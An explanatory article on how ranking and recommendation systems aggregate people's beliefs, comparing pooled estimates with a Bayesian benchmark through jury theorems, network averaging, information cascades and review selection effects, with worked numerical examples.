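# How ranking and recommendation systems pool people's beliefs, and when they amplify the majority

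## Background: evidence, beliefs and the best possible pooled estimate

Ranking and recommendation systems determine which posts, products or claims people see on an online platform, and in what order. Most of them rely on other people's behaviour. They count likes, average star ratings, move widely shared stories up a feed or, more recently, summarise what many people have posted. Any system that combines many people's judgements or choices and shows the result is an *aggregator*. People revise their beliefs based on the result, and what they do next becomes part of later results. This pooling can bring a population closer to the truth than its members could get alone, but it can also give a majority more influence or certainty than its evidence warrants. To tell these outcomes apart, we need to compare people's beliefs with what someone would believe if they had all the evidence and used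 it properly.

Suppose a platform shows the claim that zinc lozenges shorten colds, along with the number of readers who endorse it. The *state* is the fact readers are trying to learn, which here is whether the claim is true. Each reader has some evidence. One has tried the lozenges, and another half remembers a trial. A *private signal* is a piece of evidence about the state that one person holds independently of the others, meaning that once the state is fixed, knowing one reader's signal doesn't help in guessing another's. For a yes-or-no signal, the *signal accuracy*, q, is the probability that it matches the state. At q = 0.6, a reader's evidence is right six times in ten, which is weak but better than a coin flip.

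### Bayes' rule and log-odds

A reader starts with some belief in the claim, the *prior*. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, is easiest to use with odds: the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1. In the odds form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains at length, the rule is one multiplication:

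new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. With q = 0.6, a favourable signal has probability 0.6 if the lozenges work and 0.4 if they do not, so its likelihood ratio is 1.5. A reader who began at even odds moves to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. An unfavourable signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.6, so the same reader would move to 40% instead.

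Each independent signal multiplies the odds by a factor, and the logarithms of these factors add. On the scale of *log-odds*, each favourable signal of accuracy 0.6 adds 0.405 (the natural logarithm of 1.5) and each unfavourable one subtracts 0.405. The statistician I. J. Good, in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, credited Alan Turing with this additive rule and a unit for it, the ban. The rule requires the pieces of evidence to be independent of each other both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false.

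### The benchmark for a yes-or-no question

The *efficient benchmark* is the belief someone would hold who saw every private signal once and weighted each correctly. For a yes-or-no state, that person starts from the prior log-odds and adds the log-odds of every signal, with more accurate signals counting for more. If all the signals have the same accuracy, and h of them favour the claim while k go against it, favourable and unfavourable signals cancel in pairs and only the margin survives:

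odds that the claim is true = prior odds × (q / (1 − q))^(h − k)

Suppose ten readers answer, and each endorses the claim exactly when their own signal favours it. (Readers who look at the count first may not do so, which is how an information cascade starts, where people follow earlier choices whatever their own signals say.) If seven endorse and three do not, the margin is four. Starting from even odds, the posterior odds are 1.5^4, or about 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 84%. If a hundred readers split 70 to 30, the share is the same, but the margin is forty, and the odds are 1.5^40, or about 11 million to 1. The line "70% of readers agree" fits both cases because it omits the number of independent signals, which is what a Bayesian most needs.

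The prior also matters. Someone who gave the claim a 10% chance beforehand should raise that to only 36% after seeing the 7 to 3 split, but the 70 to 30 split would make even that person almost certain it is true.

The Marquis de Condorcet knew the formula for even prior odds. Christian List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derived the version that includes a prior. He noted the odd consequence that a jury of 1,000 split 507 to 493 gives better grounds for its verdict than a unanimous jury of 12, because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12.

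Many people find that hard to believe, with good reason, because the formula assumes that q is known. Atkinson and Romeijn (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, pointed out that a close vote is evidence that the question is hard, and a unanimous vote is evidence that it is easy. They treated all values of the jurors' accuracy between one half and one as equally likely before the vote, then worked out what a given vote implies about both the accuracy and the verdict. The table applies the two approaches to four votes, starting from even prior odds.

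| Vote | Share in favour | Margin | Probability the claim is true, if q = 0.6 | Probability the claim is true, if q is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 3 | 70% | 4 | 84% | 89% |
| 70 to 30 | 70% | 40 | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |
| 10 to 0 | 100% | 10 | 98% | 99.95% |
| 56 to 44 | 56% | 12 | 99% | 88% |

When the voters' accuracy is unknown, the small unanimous group is stronger evidence than the large divided one, so the margin alone no longer determines what to believe. A reader needs the percentage as well as the margin, but the percentage alone is still not enough, because the two votes with a 70% share warrant quite different beliefs.

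List also showed what happens when people are better at recognising one answer than the other, which is directly relevant to "like" buttons. Suppose readers endorse true claims 80% of the time and false claims 40% of the time. An endorsement then doubles the odds that a claim is true and a refusal divides them by three, so one of each lowers the odds by a third instead of cancelling out. A vote of 56 to 44 in favour is therefore strong evidence *against* the claim, at roughly 14,000 to 1 from even prior odds, because a true claim should have drawn about 80 endorsements and a false one about 40. Whether majority support counts for or against a claim depends on how much support a false claim would have attracted.

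### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's better-known result, from 1785, concerns the probability, before anyone votes, that the majority will be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem with two conditions. Voters must be right or wrong independently of one another, and each must have the same probability, above one half, of being right. The chance of a correct majority then rises towards certainty as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties). This happens because the share of correct votes tends towards each voter's probability of being right, just as the share of heads in many tosses of a biased coin tends towards the coin's probability of landing heads.

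When each person has a probability q = 0.6 of being right, the majority of eleven people is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 people about 98% of the time. When q is below one half, larger groups are less accurate. At q = 0.4, the majority of 101 people is right only about 2% of the time.

The 98% is an average over all the ways the vote might fall. With even prior odds, it is also the right degree of belief for somebody who learns only that most of the 101 said yes. Somebody who learns the actual split can make a better estimate, which may be much less certain. The majority is only 60% likely to be right after a 51 to 50 vote, the same as one person, but about 99.98% likely after a 61 to 40 vote.

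Real crowds break the independence condition more often than any other. Even people who vote in secret and never speak to each other may have read the same newspaper story, and a misleading story will push them towards the same mistake. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a version of the theorem that allows for shared influences. In that version, a larger group still has a more reliable majority, but the majority cannot be right more often than the shared evidence points to the right answer. If the evidence does so nine times in ten and misleads otherwise, the majority in a crowd of a million is right nine times in ten.

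### Numerical questions, and people who average each other

Often the state is a quantity, such as the number of days by which the lozenges shorten a cold. If everyone's estimate is right on average and equally reliable, and the errors are independent, the best way to pool the estimates is the plain average. Its variance (the average squared error) is inversely proportional to the number of people. In the classic case, visitors to a Plymouth fair in 1906 guessed the dressed weight of an ox. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (Eger, 2018) reports that the scientist Francis Galton pooled 787 guesses to get 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight.

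When some estimates are more reliable than others, the benchmark is the *precision-weighted mean*, which weights each estimate by one over its variance:

pooled estimate = Σ(sᵢ / σᵢ²) / Σ(1 / σᵢ²)

Here sᵢ is person i's estimate and σᵢ² its variance. With normally distributed errors and no prior information, Bayes' rule gives the same pooled estimate. Suppose one reader estimates two days from a large trial, with a standard deviation of half a day, and another estimates five days from a small trial, with a standard deviation of one day. The precisions are 4 and 1, and the pooled estimate is 2.6 days. The plain average, 3.5 days, is less reliable than the first reader's estimate alone, because its standard deviation is about 0.56 days rather than 0.5. Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022) proved in *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks* that social influence pools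 a group's estimates optimally if and only if each person's weight in the final result is proportional to their precision. Influence that shifts weight towards less accurate members makes the group's estimate worse than if they had never talked.

People's weights depend on whom they listen to. In the standard simple model, the *DeGroot rule* (named after the statistician Morris DeGroot), everyone repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they pay attention to. The list of beliefs at step t is p(t) = T p(t − 1), where T is the table of weights and Tᵢⱼ is the share of attention that person i gives to person j.

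*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) illustrates the rule with a three-person network. Ana listens equally to Ben and Carl, Ben listens only to Ana, and Carl listens only to Ben. They start with estimates of 1, 2 and 6 days. After one round they hold 4, 1 and 2; after two rounds, 1.5, 4 and 1. With further rounds the swings shrink, and all three estimates converge on 2.4 days. This is a weighted average of the starting estimates, with weights of two fifths each for Ana and Ben and one fifth for Carl. These weights are called *influences*. A person's influence is the sum of their listeners' influences, each multiplied by the share of attention that listener gives them. If the three starting estimates were equally reliable, the benchmark would be their plain average, 3 days, so the network would give Carl too little weight for reasons unrelated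 to evidence.

The first round of averaging is what Bayes' rule requires if the errors are normal and the weights match the precisions of the neighbours' signals. In later rounds, people make the mistake of keeping the same weights even though their neighbours' beliefs now include evidence they have already heard, some of it their own.

Golub and Jackson proved that a large crowd of such people reaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero as the crowd grows. If everyone's signal is equally reliable, with variance σ², the consensus has variance σ² times the sum of the squared influences. Since the influences add up to one, that sum is no larger than the largest influence, so the error vanishes if the largest influence does. Otherwise, one person's private mistake continues to affect the consensus however large the crowd becomes.

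A large crowd is therefore not enough on its own. Suppose a celebrity exchanges views with everybody, everyone else exchanges views only with the celebrity, and each person divides their attention equally among their contacts and themselves. In a network of mutual links like this one, a person's influence is proportional to their number of links, so the celebrity has about one third of the total influence whether the crowd has a thousand people or a million.

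The condition covers only very large crowds, and a finite crowd that satisfies it may still fall well short of the benchmark. It also assumes that initial beliefs are independent and right on average. Eger thought the second assumption largely implausible, and showed that when enough people start out biased, the consensus can end up arbitrarily far from the truth, even in a model where people learn to trust those who have been accurate before. The standard DeGroot model also assumes that everyone starts with a signal. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2019), in *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, extended it to networks in which few people have one, which is surely closer to the situation of most readers of a health claim.

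### What aggregators show, and how users read it

Hardly any platform displays the full list of signals that the benchmark requires. A like count shows how many people endorsed a claim, but usually not how many read it without endorsing it. An average rating of 4.3 stars has the same defect as the bare "70%" unless the number of raters is also shown. A ranking shows the order of the items but not the distances between them. A feed shows a handful of posts out of many thousands, chosen by a rule that few users know. A summary, now often written by a language model, reduces all the posts to a few sentences, so readers can't tell how many people held each view. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) represents such a system as a weighted average of the population's beliefs, with weights that reflect whose beliefs its training data contain.

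How a display affects beliefs also depends on the user. A *Bayesian user* updates by Bayes' rule and accounts for how the displayed information was selected. A *naive user* averages or counts the displayed information without accounting for selection or repetition, much as people do under the DeGroot rule.

A naive user and a Bayesian user can reach very different estimates from the same comments. Suppose ten people with signals of accuracy 0.6 have commented on the zinc claim, and the platform shows three favourable comments whenever at least three exist. A naive user sees only three endorsements, multiplies even odds by 1.5^3, and concludes that the claim is 77% likely to be true. A Bayesian user who knows the rule learns only that at least three of the ten comments were favourable. That would happen 99% of the time if the claim were true and 83% of the time if it were false, so the Bayesian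 user's estimate rises from 50% to 54%.

Allowing for selection can sometimes mean giving a story more weight. *Learning from Viral Information* (Dasaratha and He, 2022) studies users who know how their feed picks stories and can therefore treat a story's popularity as evidence in its own right. The people who shared the story had seen others and judged it in light of them, so a Bayesian user can learn more from a few popular posts than from the same number drawn at random.

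## What it means to amplify a majority belief

Critics often accuse platforms of amplifying a view without saying what baseline they are using. The philosopher Lazar (2024), in *Lecture II*, pointed out that "amplify" presupposes a baseline, and that the obvious candidates are awkward. Every post on a platform is amplified compared with a post on a private server. One could instead compare a post's views with those of the average post, or with the views it would have had if the platform had not intervened at all, but Lazar wondered whether that last idea makes sense.

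Researchers choose baselines to suit their questions. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 AI-controlled accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 US presidential election. They found more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. The comparison between the feeds is fair, but the chronological feed is not a representative sample of the evidence on any question, since its contents depend on whom people follow and who posts most. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) instead uses what users value as its baseline, and counts a topic as amplified if people who get little out of it systematically consume it.

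On a factual question, *majority amplification* means giving the majority's belief more influence, exposure or certainty than it would have under the efficient benchmark. A majority that holds most of the evidence should have most of the influence, so a system does not amplify its belief merely by letting it prevail.

### Influence, exposure and certainty

A group has *excess influence* when its weight in the final belief exceeds its share of the evidence. Suppose a group of 80 people and a group of 20 are estimating how many days zinc lozenges take off a cold, and everyone's estimate is equally reliable. They repeatedly average their contacts' estimates (the DeGroot rule), and two people in the same group are four times as likely to be linked as two people in different groups. Majority members then have about twice as many contacts as minority members. Influence is proportional to contacts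 when links are mutual, so the majority gets about 89% of the influence with 80% of the evidence.

If the majority's private estimates average 3 days and the minority's average 2, the benchmark is 2.8 days and the network settles on 2.9. This example follows a two-group model by Acemoglu and colleagues, who call the difference between the benchmark and the network's estimate the *learning gap*. The gap is small here, and it would be zero if the two groups' averages were equal, because distorted weights affect the result only when the groups' evidence differs. It can arise without a feed and without overconfidence, since people can attach an accurate margin of error to the 2.9.

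*Excess exposure* occurs when a platform shows a claim more often than its share of the stories. Suppose 60 of 100 stories favour the lozenges, and each of these is three times as popular as each of the others. A feed that fills its places in proportion to popularity will give favourable stories 82% of them. A Bayesian user who knows the rule and the threefold difference can work back to the original 60 to 40 and believe what the benchmark recommends. A naive user will take the 82% at face value, so excess exposure turns into excess influence. (Knowing the rule is not always enough. Dasaratha and He showed that a feed that favours popular stories strongly enough can mislead even Bayesian users.)

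*Excess certainty* is confidence beyond what the evidence supports. For example, the ten readers who split 7 to 3 on the zinc claim each have a signal of accuracy 0.6. If someone quotes every comment once, each comment appears twice, and the favourable share is still 70%. But a naive user now counts 14 against 6, a margin of eight instead of four, and becomes 96% confident when the evidence supports only 84%.

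### Eight against two

Suppose eight readers endorse the claim and two reject it. A platform that reports the share of readers who agree would show 80% in each of the cases below, which all start from even prior odds.

| Who disagrees | Evidence for the claim (likelihood ratio) | Evidence against it (likelihood ratio) | Probability that the eight are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight people with q = 0.6 against two with q = 0.9 | 25.6 | 81 | 24% |
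| Eight people repeating one source with q = 0.6 against two independent signals with q = 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 40% |
| Eight independent people against two, all with q = 0.6 | 25.6 | 2.25 | 92% |

**A better-informed minority.** Each of the eight multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 1.5, for a combined factor of 1.5^8, or 25.6. Each of the two better-informed readers multiplies the odds against it by 9, for a combined factor of 81. The odds are 81 to 25.6 that the minority is right, a probability of about 76%. Nitzan and Paroush proved that weighting votes by log-odds, as the benchmark does, gives the fewest errors when judgements are independent and everyone's accuracy is known. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, studied how low the error rate gets. The rule gives a person with an accuracy of 0.9 as much weight as 5.4 people with an accuracy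 of 0.6, so eleven people with an accuracy of 0.6 would be needed to outvote the two experts.

A group like this is less accurate when every vote counts equally. Over many yes-or-no questions, the weighted vote of these ten people would be right about 94% of the time. A simple majority, with ties settled by a coin toss, would be right about 85% of the time, which is less often than either expert alone.

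A platform does not know in advance how accurate each person is. Berend and Kontorovich considered estimating accuracy from past answers, and noted that no decision rule is best for every combination of abilities. For short track records, they analysed a more cautious rule that weights each person by their past success rate minus one half. This rule benefits less from a single outstanding expert. Where there is no track record, other methods rely on clues in people's answers. One is the surprisingly popular rule, for which people also predict how others will answer.

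If eight people repeat the same article, they contribute one signal between them. The two dissenters contribute two, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 that the minority is right, a probability of 60%. Adding another thousand people who repeat the article would not change these odds.

Real readers usually judge what an article shows as well as repeating it. Their majority still cannot be more reliable than the evidence they share. Dietrich and List (2004) showed in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this limit applies even to a unanimous verdict. Suppose an article points to the truth 70% of the time and each reader interprets it correctly 80% of the time. One reader's verdict is then right 62% of the time. If eight readers all reach the same verdict, it is 70% likely to be right.

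When ten signals are independent and equally accurate, and eight of them support a claim, the majority should prevail, and showing its view prominently helps. Someone whose own signal goes against the claim would start out 40% confident in it, and should be 88% confident after learning of the 8 to 2 split. A feed that gave the two sides equal space for balance would amplify the minority, because it would leave a naive user who had no other evidence at 50% when the signals support 92%.

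### How many opinions a crowd is worth

Outright copying is an extreme case. More often people's errors only partly coincide, because they use similar sources or reason in similar ways. Suppose n people make estimates that are right on average, each with variance σ², and that the correlation between any two people's errors is r, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The variance of their average is

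σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent errors it would be σ² divided by the number of people. Setting the two equal shows how many independent people would do as well:

effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation r of only 0.1, a hundred people are equivalent to about nine independent ones. A million are equivalent to just under ten, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

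Errors are easiest to measure when the correct answers are known, and some of the clearest figures come from panels of language models that researchers use as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. The models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. If nine independent judges of similar accuracy had agreed unanimously, they would have been right 99.99% of the time, so treating the models' unanimity as nine separate confirmations greatly overstates its reliability.

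A panel can be useful even when its effective number of independent votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 AI judges for e-commerce data that was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed each of its members. The correlation was 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families, so adding a judge from a new family would have helped more than adding one from a family already on the panel.

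The formula is about averages, however, and is easy to overuse. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula gives the variance of raw averaged errors only if everyone's errors have the same variance. The problem is worse for majority votes, because the outcome depends on the pattern of correlations among the errors.

If the members of a very large crowd are each right 60% of the time, and the correlation between any two of them is 0.1, the crowd is worth about ten independent opinions. This correlation can arise when people judge independently on nine questions in ten and all repeat the same rumour on the tenth, where the rumour is also right 60% of the time. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (McCaul, 2026) considers an occasional common input of this kind. The majority is almost always right on the independent questions and right 60% of the time on the others, so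 it is right about 96% of the time overall.

In the other crowd, a rumour circulates about every question. Each person has about a 32% chance of repeating it, and otherwise judges independently. When the rumour is false, only 41% of people answer correctly, so the majority follows the rumour. Overall, the majority is right only 60% of the time. A little imitation on every question lowers the majority's accuracy far more here than complete imitation on a few. The effective number is therefore a useful warning about repeated evidence, but it can't replace knowing where people's opinions came from.

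### Why agreement is no measure of accuracy

When people reach the same belief separately, their agreement is evidence that the belief is correct. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) points out that how often an adviser agrees with you can be a clue to their reliability if the two of you observe independently, but an adviser who shares your biases will agree with you and make the same mistakes.

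For numerical estimates, a simple identity separates agreement from accuracy. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, cite it as the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

Suppose the lozenges shorten colds by 3 days, and three people estimate 1, 3 and 8. Their average is 4, which has a squared error of 1. The individuals' squared errors average 9.67, and subtracting the variance of their estimates, 8.67, again gives 1. If all three now adopt the average, the variance falls to zero and the typical person is much closer to the truth, but the group's answer is still 4. If they all defer to the person who said 8, the variance also falls to zero, but the group's squared error rises to 25.

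In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, described by Mavrodiev and colleagues, students who could see others' answers to factual questions gave more similar answers and grew more confident, but the group did not become significantly more accurate. In the computer simulations in *Enhanced or distorted wisdom of crowds?* (Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2020), social influence improved the collective estimate only in rare cases. Mavrodiev and colleagues had argued earlier that the effect depends on how accurate and how diverse the group is at the outset. That seems the safer conclusion, because how often a simulation shows improvement depends on the starting points its designers choose.

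The same caution applies to AI judges. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European human rights cases, three models agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did, but the models' scores followed the human ranking only weakly. The study describes this as "reliability is not validity." Even Kohli's answer key was a majority opinion, the most common label among 100 people, so a model that disagreed counted as wrong even if those people had shared a mistake.

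### Polarization, filter bubbles and popularity bias

*Polarization*, in which people's beliefs move apart into opposing camps, is different from amplifying a majority belief. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, everybody ends up with the same belief, yet the majority can have too much influence over what that belief is. Two camps of equal size can also drift apart with no majority to amplify.

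In a *filter bubble*, personalization mostly shows people content that fits their existing views, so different people see different things. Majority amplification doesn't require personalization, because a single ranking shown to everyone can cause it. Morosini and colleagues found signs of both kinds of selection on X. The algorithmic feed boosted right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, but reduced left-leaning posts only for right-leaning accounts, which is closer to a filter bubble. A bubble might protect a minority from the wider majority while amplifying the most common view inside it.

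In product recommendation, *popularity bias* is the tendency to recommend popular items more than their popularity warrants. It concerns exposure, and often taste, where there is no fact to learn. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), which studies users who edit their playlists to promote a song, measures amplification as the share of recommendations the song gains divided by the share of playlists they changed. If editing 1% of playlists gained the song 5% of recommendations, its amplification would be 5. A small minority can score highly on this measure without anyone being mistaken. By contrast, ratings that people consult to learn whether a kettle leaks are evidence about a fact.

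A loss of diversity of opinion is not the same as amplification, because successful pooling also removes disagreement. People who started with the same prior and saw every signal would all hold the same belief. The concern is losing independent evidence, which happens when people repeat what they have seen instead of reporting what they know.

### Questions without a true answer

The benchmark applies only when there is a fact to be right or wrong about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems, the theorems apply only to decisions that can be correct or incorrect. These include some actions, such as a conviction, which is correct if the defendant is guilty. Whether preferences or values can be correct is more controversial. If they cannot, signal accuracy and excess certainty have no meaning for them.

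Influence and exposure can still be compared with another baseline, such as each person counting equally. But equal counting is a principle of fairness and needs its own defence. Lazar has this kind of work in mind when he calls for a theory of "communicative justice" to guide how platforms distribute attention.

Many arguments about values also contain factual questions. Whether a city should build a stadium may have no true answer, but there are true answers to how much it would cost and how many residents want it. If 60% of residents are in favour but 82% of the posts in a feed are, a user who assumes the feed is representative will make a factual error by overestimating public support.

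## Counts and ratings of earlier choices

A running count of endorsements is one of the simplest ways to pool people's beliefs. When people see the count before they choose, later endorsements can stop adding information after the first few, even as the count keeps growing. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed why. The people in both models are Bayesian and care only about choosing correctly, so the failure does not depend on carelessness or a wish to conform.

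### How a cascade starts

Suppose readers judge the zinc claim one at a time, each starting from even odds that it is true. Each has an independent signal that is correct with probability q = 0.6, and sees how many earlier readers endorsed or rejected the claim, but not why. When the evidence is evenly balanced, readers follow their own signal.

The first reader has only their own signal and follows it, so the second reader can infer that signal from the choice. If the second reader's own signal agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and the second reader follows their own. Either way, the second choice also reveals the second reader's signal.

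Suppose the first two readers both endorse the claim. The third reader then knows of two favourable signals, and an unfavourable signal of their own would cancel only one of them. The odds would still be 1.5 to 1 in favour, so the third reader endorses the claim whatever their own signal is. The fourth reader can work this out, so they learn nothing from the third endorsement and face the same choice. So does every later reader, and the result is an information cascade. If the first two readers disagree instead, their signals cancel and the third reader is in the same position as the first. A cascade begins once either choice leads by two, and later choices then reveal nothing new about the claim.

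In any pair of readers who follow their own signals, both are right with probability 0.36, both are wrong with probability 0.16, and they split with probability 0.48. A split only postpones the cascade, so the probability that the cascade is wrong is

0.16 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.16 / 0.52, or about 31%.

This calculation does not depend on the number of readers. A cascade starts after about four readers on average, and 97% of the time it has started by the tenth. A crowd of a million people who choose this way is right 69% of the time, compared with 60% for one person alone and about 98% for the majority of 101 people who choose independently.

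Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that people choose at random when the evidence is balanced, which raises the probability of a wrong cascade to about 37%. The second reader may then agree with the first by chance, and the third cannot tell whether the second reader's own evidence supported that choice.

This happens even if a platform shows only the difference between the numbers of people for and against, as the same paper noted. A naive user who sees 1,000 endorsements and no rejections will be practically certain of the claim. A Bayesian user will be only 69% confident, because only the first two endorsements carry any evidence. The Bayesian user is not overconfident, but still loses nearly all the evidence the 1,000 readers had. If the claim is false, about 600 of them had signals against it and endorsed it anyway.

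Banerjee gave an extreme example with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Before receiving a signal, each of 100 diners thinks there is a 51% chance that A is better. Ninety-nine of their signals favour B, but the one diner whose signal favours A arrives first and goes there. The second diner's signal cancels the first's, so the second diner chooses A on the initial odds, and all the others follow. Someone who saw every signal would be almost certain that B was better.

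If the second diner had followed their own signal, the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone else. Banerjee called this harm to later diners the *herd externality*. He showed that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

### Early experts and late evidence

Because so few signals decide the outcome, small differences among the first readers have large effects. Suppose the first reader's signal has an accuracy of 0.61 and everyone else's is still 0.6. The second reader now defers to the first even when their signals disagree, so the cascade starts immediately. It is right 61% of the time instead of 69%, so the first reader's slightly better signal makes nearly everyone else less accurate.

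In *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of three decades of this research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues observed that some courts seem to have understood the problem. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, and US Navy courts still use a similar order.

Cascades are also easy to break. Suppose a newspaper reports a study against the zinc claim that is as reliable as one reader's signal. The study cancels one of the two signals behind the cascade, so the next reader's own signal affects their choice again, even if a million people have endorsed the claim. The 1992 paper shows how much occasional public evidence helps when q = 0.75. Without any, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%.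 A long-standing consensus of this kind can therefore collapse quickly, unlike one that people maintain by punishing dissenters.

### What happens when the assumptions change

Cascades depend on people seeing earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. If readers could see one another's evidence, they would keep learning and eventually reach the truth. A finer rating scale sometimes helps too, because people reveal more when they can express degrees of belief than when they can only endorse or reject.

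The survey considers people who report how likely a claim is by choosing from evenly spaced options. On a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, a first reader with a signal of accuracy 0.7 is 70% or 30% confident and so picks 75% or 25%, which reveals the signal. With an accuracy of 0.6, however, the first reader is 60% or 40% confident, and the nearest option in both cases is 50%. Picking it reveals nothing, so the next reader is in the same position. At an accuracy of 0.7, going from three options to five reduces the typical long-run error from 50 percentage points to fewer than 20, but at 0.51, even going from three to 49 makes no difference.

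The example also limits how strong any reader's evidence can be. If a few readers have signals of accuracy 0.9, one who arrives after two endorsements with an unfavourable signal will reject the claim, since odds of 9 to 1 against outweigh odds of 2.25 to 1 in favour. Anyone who saw the sequence would realise that only strong evidence could have produced this rejection. A bare total, such as 200 endorsements and one rejection, does not show that the rejection came last. But if no such reader objects for a long time, the lack of objections becomes evidence for the claim, and eventually even the readers with stronger signals endorse it regardless of what those signals indicate.

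Smith and Sørensen (1996) proved in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* that a crowd can settle permanently on the wrong choice if and only if there is a limit to how strong one person's private evidence can be. Without such a limit, somebody eventually has enough evidence to overturn any mistaken consensus.

This may not offer much comfort. According to the survey, learning can still be extremely slow, and for some distributions of signals the expected time until the last wrong choice is infinite. The survey also argues that no data could show whether very strong signals are very rare or absent.

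In these models each person chooses once and leaves, but people on a platform often return, learn more and see what others now think. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) studies a group whose members each receive a new signal in every round, make a choice, and then see everybody's choices. For a person working alone, the chance of being wrong after t rounds falls roughly as e^(−rt), where r depends on the quality of the signals. If n people shared all their signals, it would fall roughly as e^(−nrt). If they see one another's choices but not one another's signals, and the signals are normally distributed, it falls no faster than e^(−4rt), however large the group.

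Four people who share their signals will eventually outperform a million who see only one another's choices. In a group of 100, those choices convey at most 4% of the private evidence. This happens because an early consensus is hard to break. Each member sees that nobody has dissented, takes this as evidence for the consensus, and needs ever stronger evidence to dissent. If a wrong consensus lasts long enough, every member's own evidence will strongly favour the right answer, yet nobody will change their choice.

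This happens almost immediately in large groups. Harel and colleagues considered groups of increasing size, with each person's signal weakening as the group grows, so that the whole group's signals from one round would identify the truth 84% of the time at every size. After four rounds, people who shared their signals would be right about 98% of the time. In a very large group where people see only each other's choices, everyone will almost certainly still be following the first-round majority by then, which is right about 79% of the time.

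*Learning Through Imitation* (2026) found the same pattern in a laboratory experiment with people. Larger groups learned faster than small ones when members could see both the signals and the choices of others, but group size did not affect the speed of learning when they could see only choices.

### Who writes the reviews

Ratings should be less vulnerable to cascades than endorsements, because reviewers can report what happened when they used the product. But the people who buy a product are not a random sample, and their tastes differ. Smith and Sørensen (2000) showed that differences in taste alone can stop people from learning. Beliefs may settle at a point where no one can draw a clear lesson from past choices, while people with each kind of taste continue to split between two options.

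Reviews have a related problem, which *Learning from Reviews* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) calls the *selection effect*. People who expect to like a product are more likely to buy it and therefore to review it. As the product's reputation worsens, enthusiasts make up a larger share of its buyers.

Suppose half of a film's potential audience are fans of its genre. Fans enjoy a good film 95% of the time and a bad one 85% of the time. The others enjoy a good film 55% of the time and a bad one 15% of the time. Everyone who watches leaves a positive or negative review.

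| Who watches | Positive reviews if the film is good | Positive reviews if the film is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 75% | 50% |
| Fans only | 95% | 85% |

A bad film that only fans watch may be rated 85%, while a good film that everyone watches is rated 75%. A naive user compares the two ratings and chooses the bad film. A Bayesian user who knows that only fans watched it recognises that 85% is a poor score. If bad early reviews drive away everyone except fans, the film's rating will rise even though the film is no better, and naive users may come back.

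In the model, a customer's satisfaction is the product's quality, plus a personal taste known before buying and a personal reaction discovered only by using it, minus the price. Quality is either high or low. Customers buy if they expect to be satisfied, and their actual satisfaction determines their review. Reactions must vary enough that even the keenest buyer sometimes gives a good product the worst review or a bad product the best one, because otherwise a single review could reveal whether the product is good.

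Under this condition and a few mild ones, Bayesian users eventually learn the product's quality if they can see the full history, including the customers who decided not to buy. They can work out what each earlier customer believed, and therefore who would have bought, and correct for it. A summary such as an average omits this information, so learning from summaries requires stronger assumptions, which Acemoglu and colleagues considered reasonable.

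When people do learn, they learn exponentially fast under both systems. The speed depends on how differently people review good and bad products, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For a good product, this is the average amount that one review adds to the log-odds that the product is good. In the film example, it is 0.13 when everyone watches and 0.05 when only fans do. The average log-odds would reach the equivalent of 99% confidence after about 35 reviews from the whole audience, or about 91 from fans.

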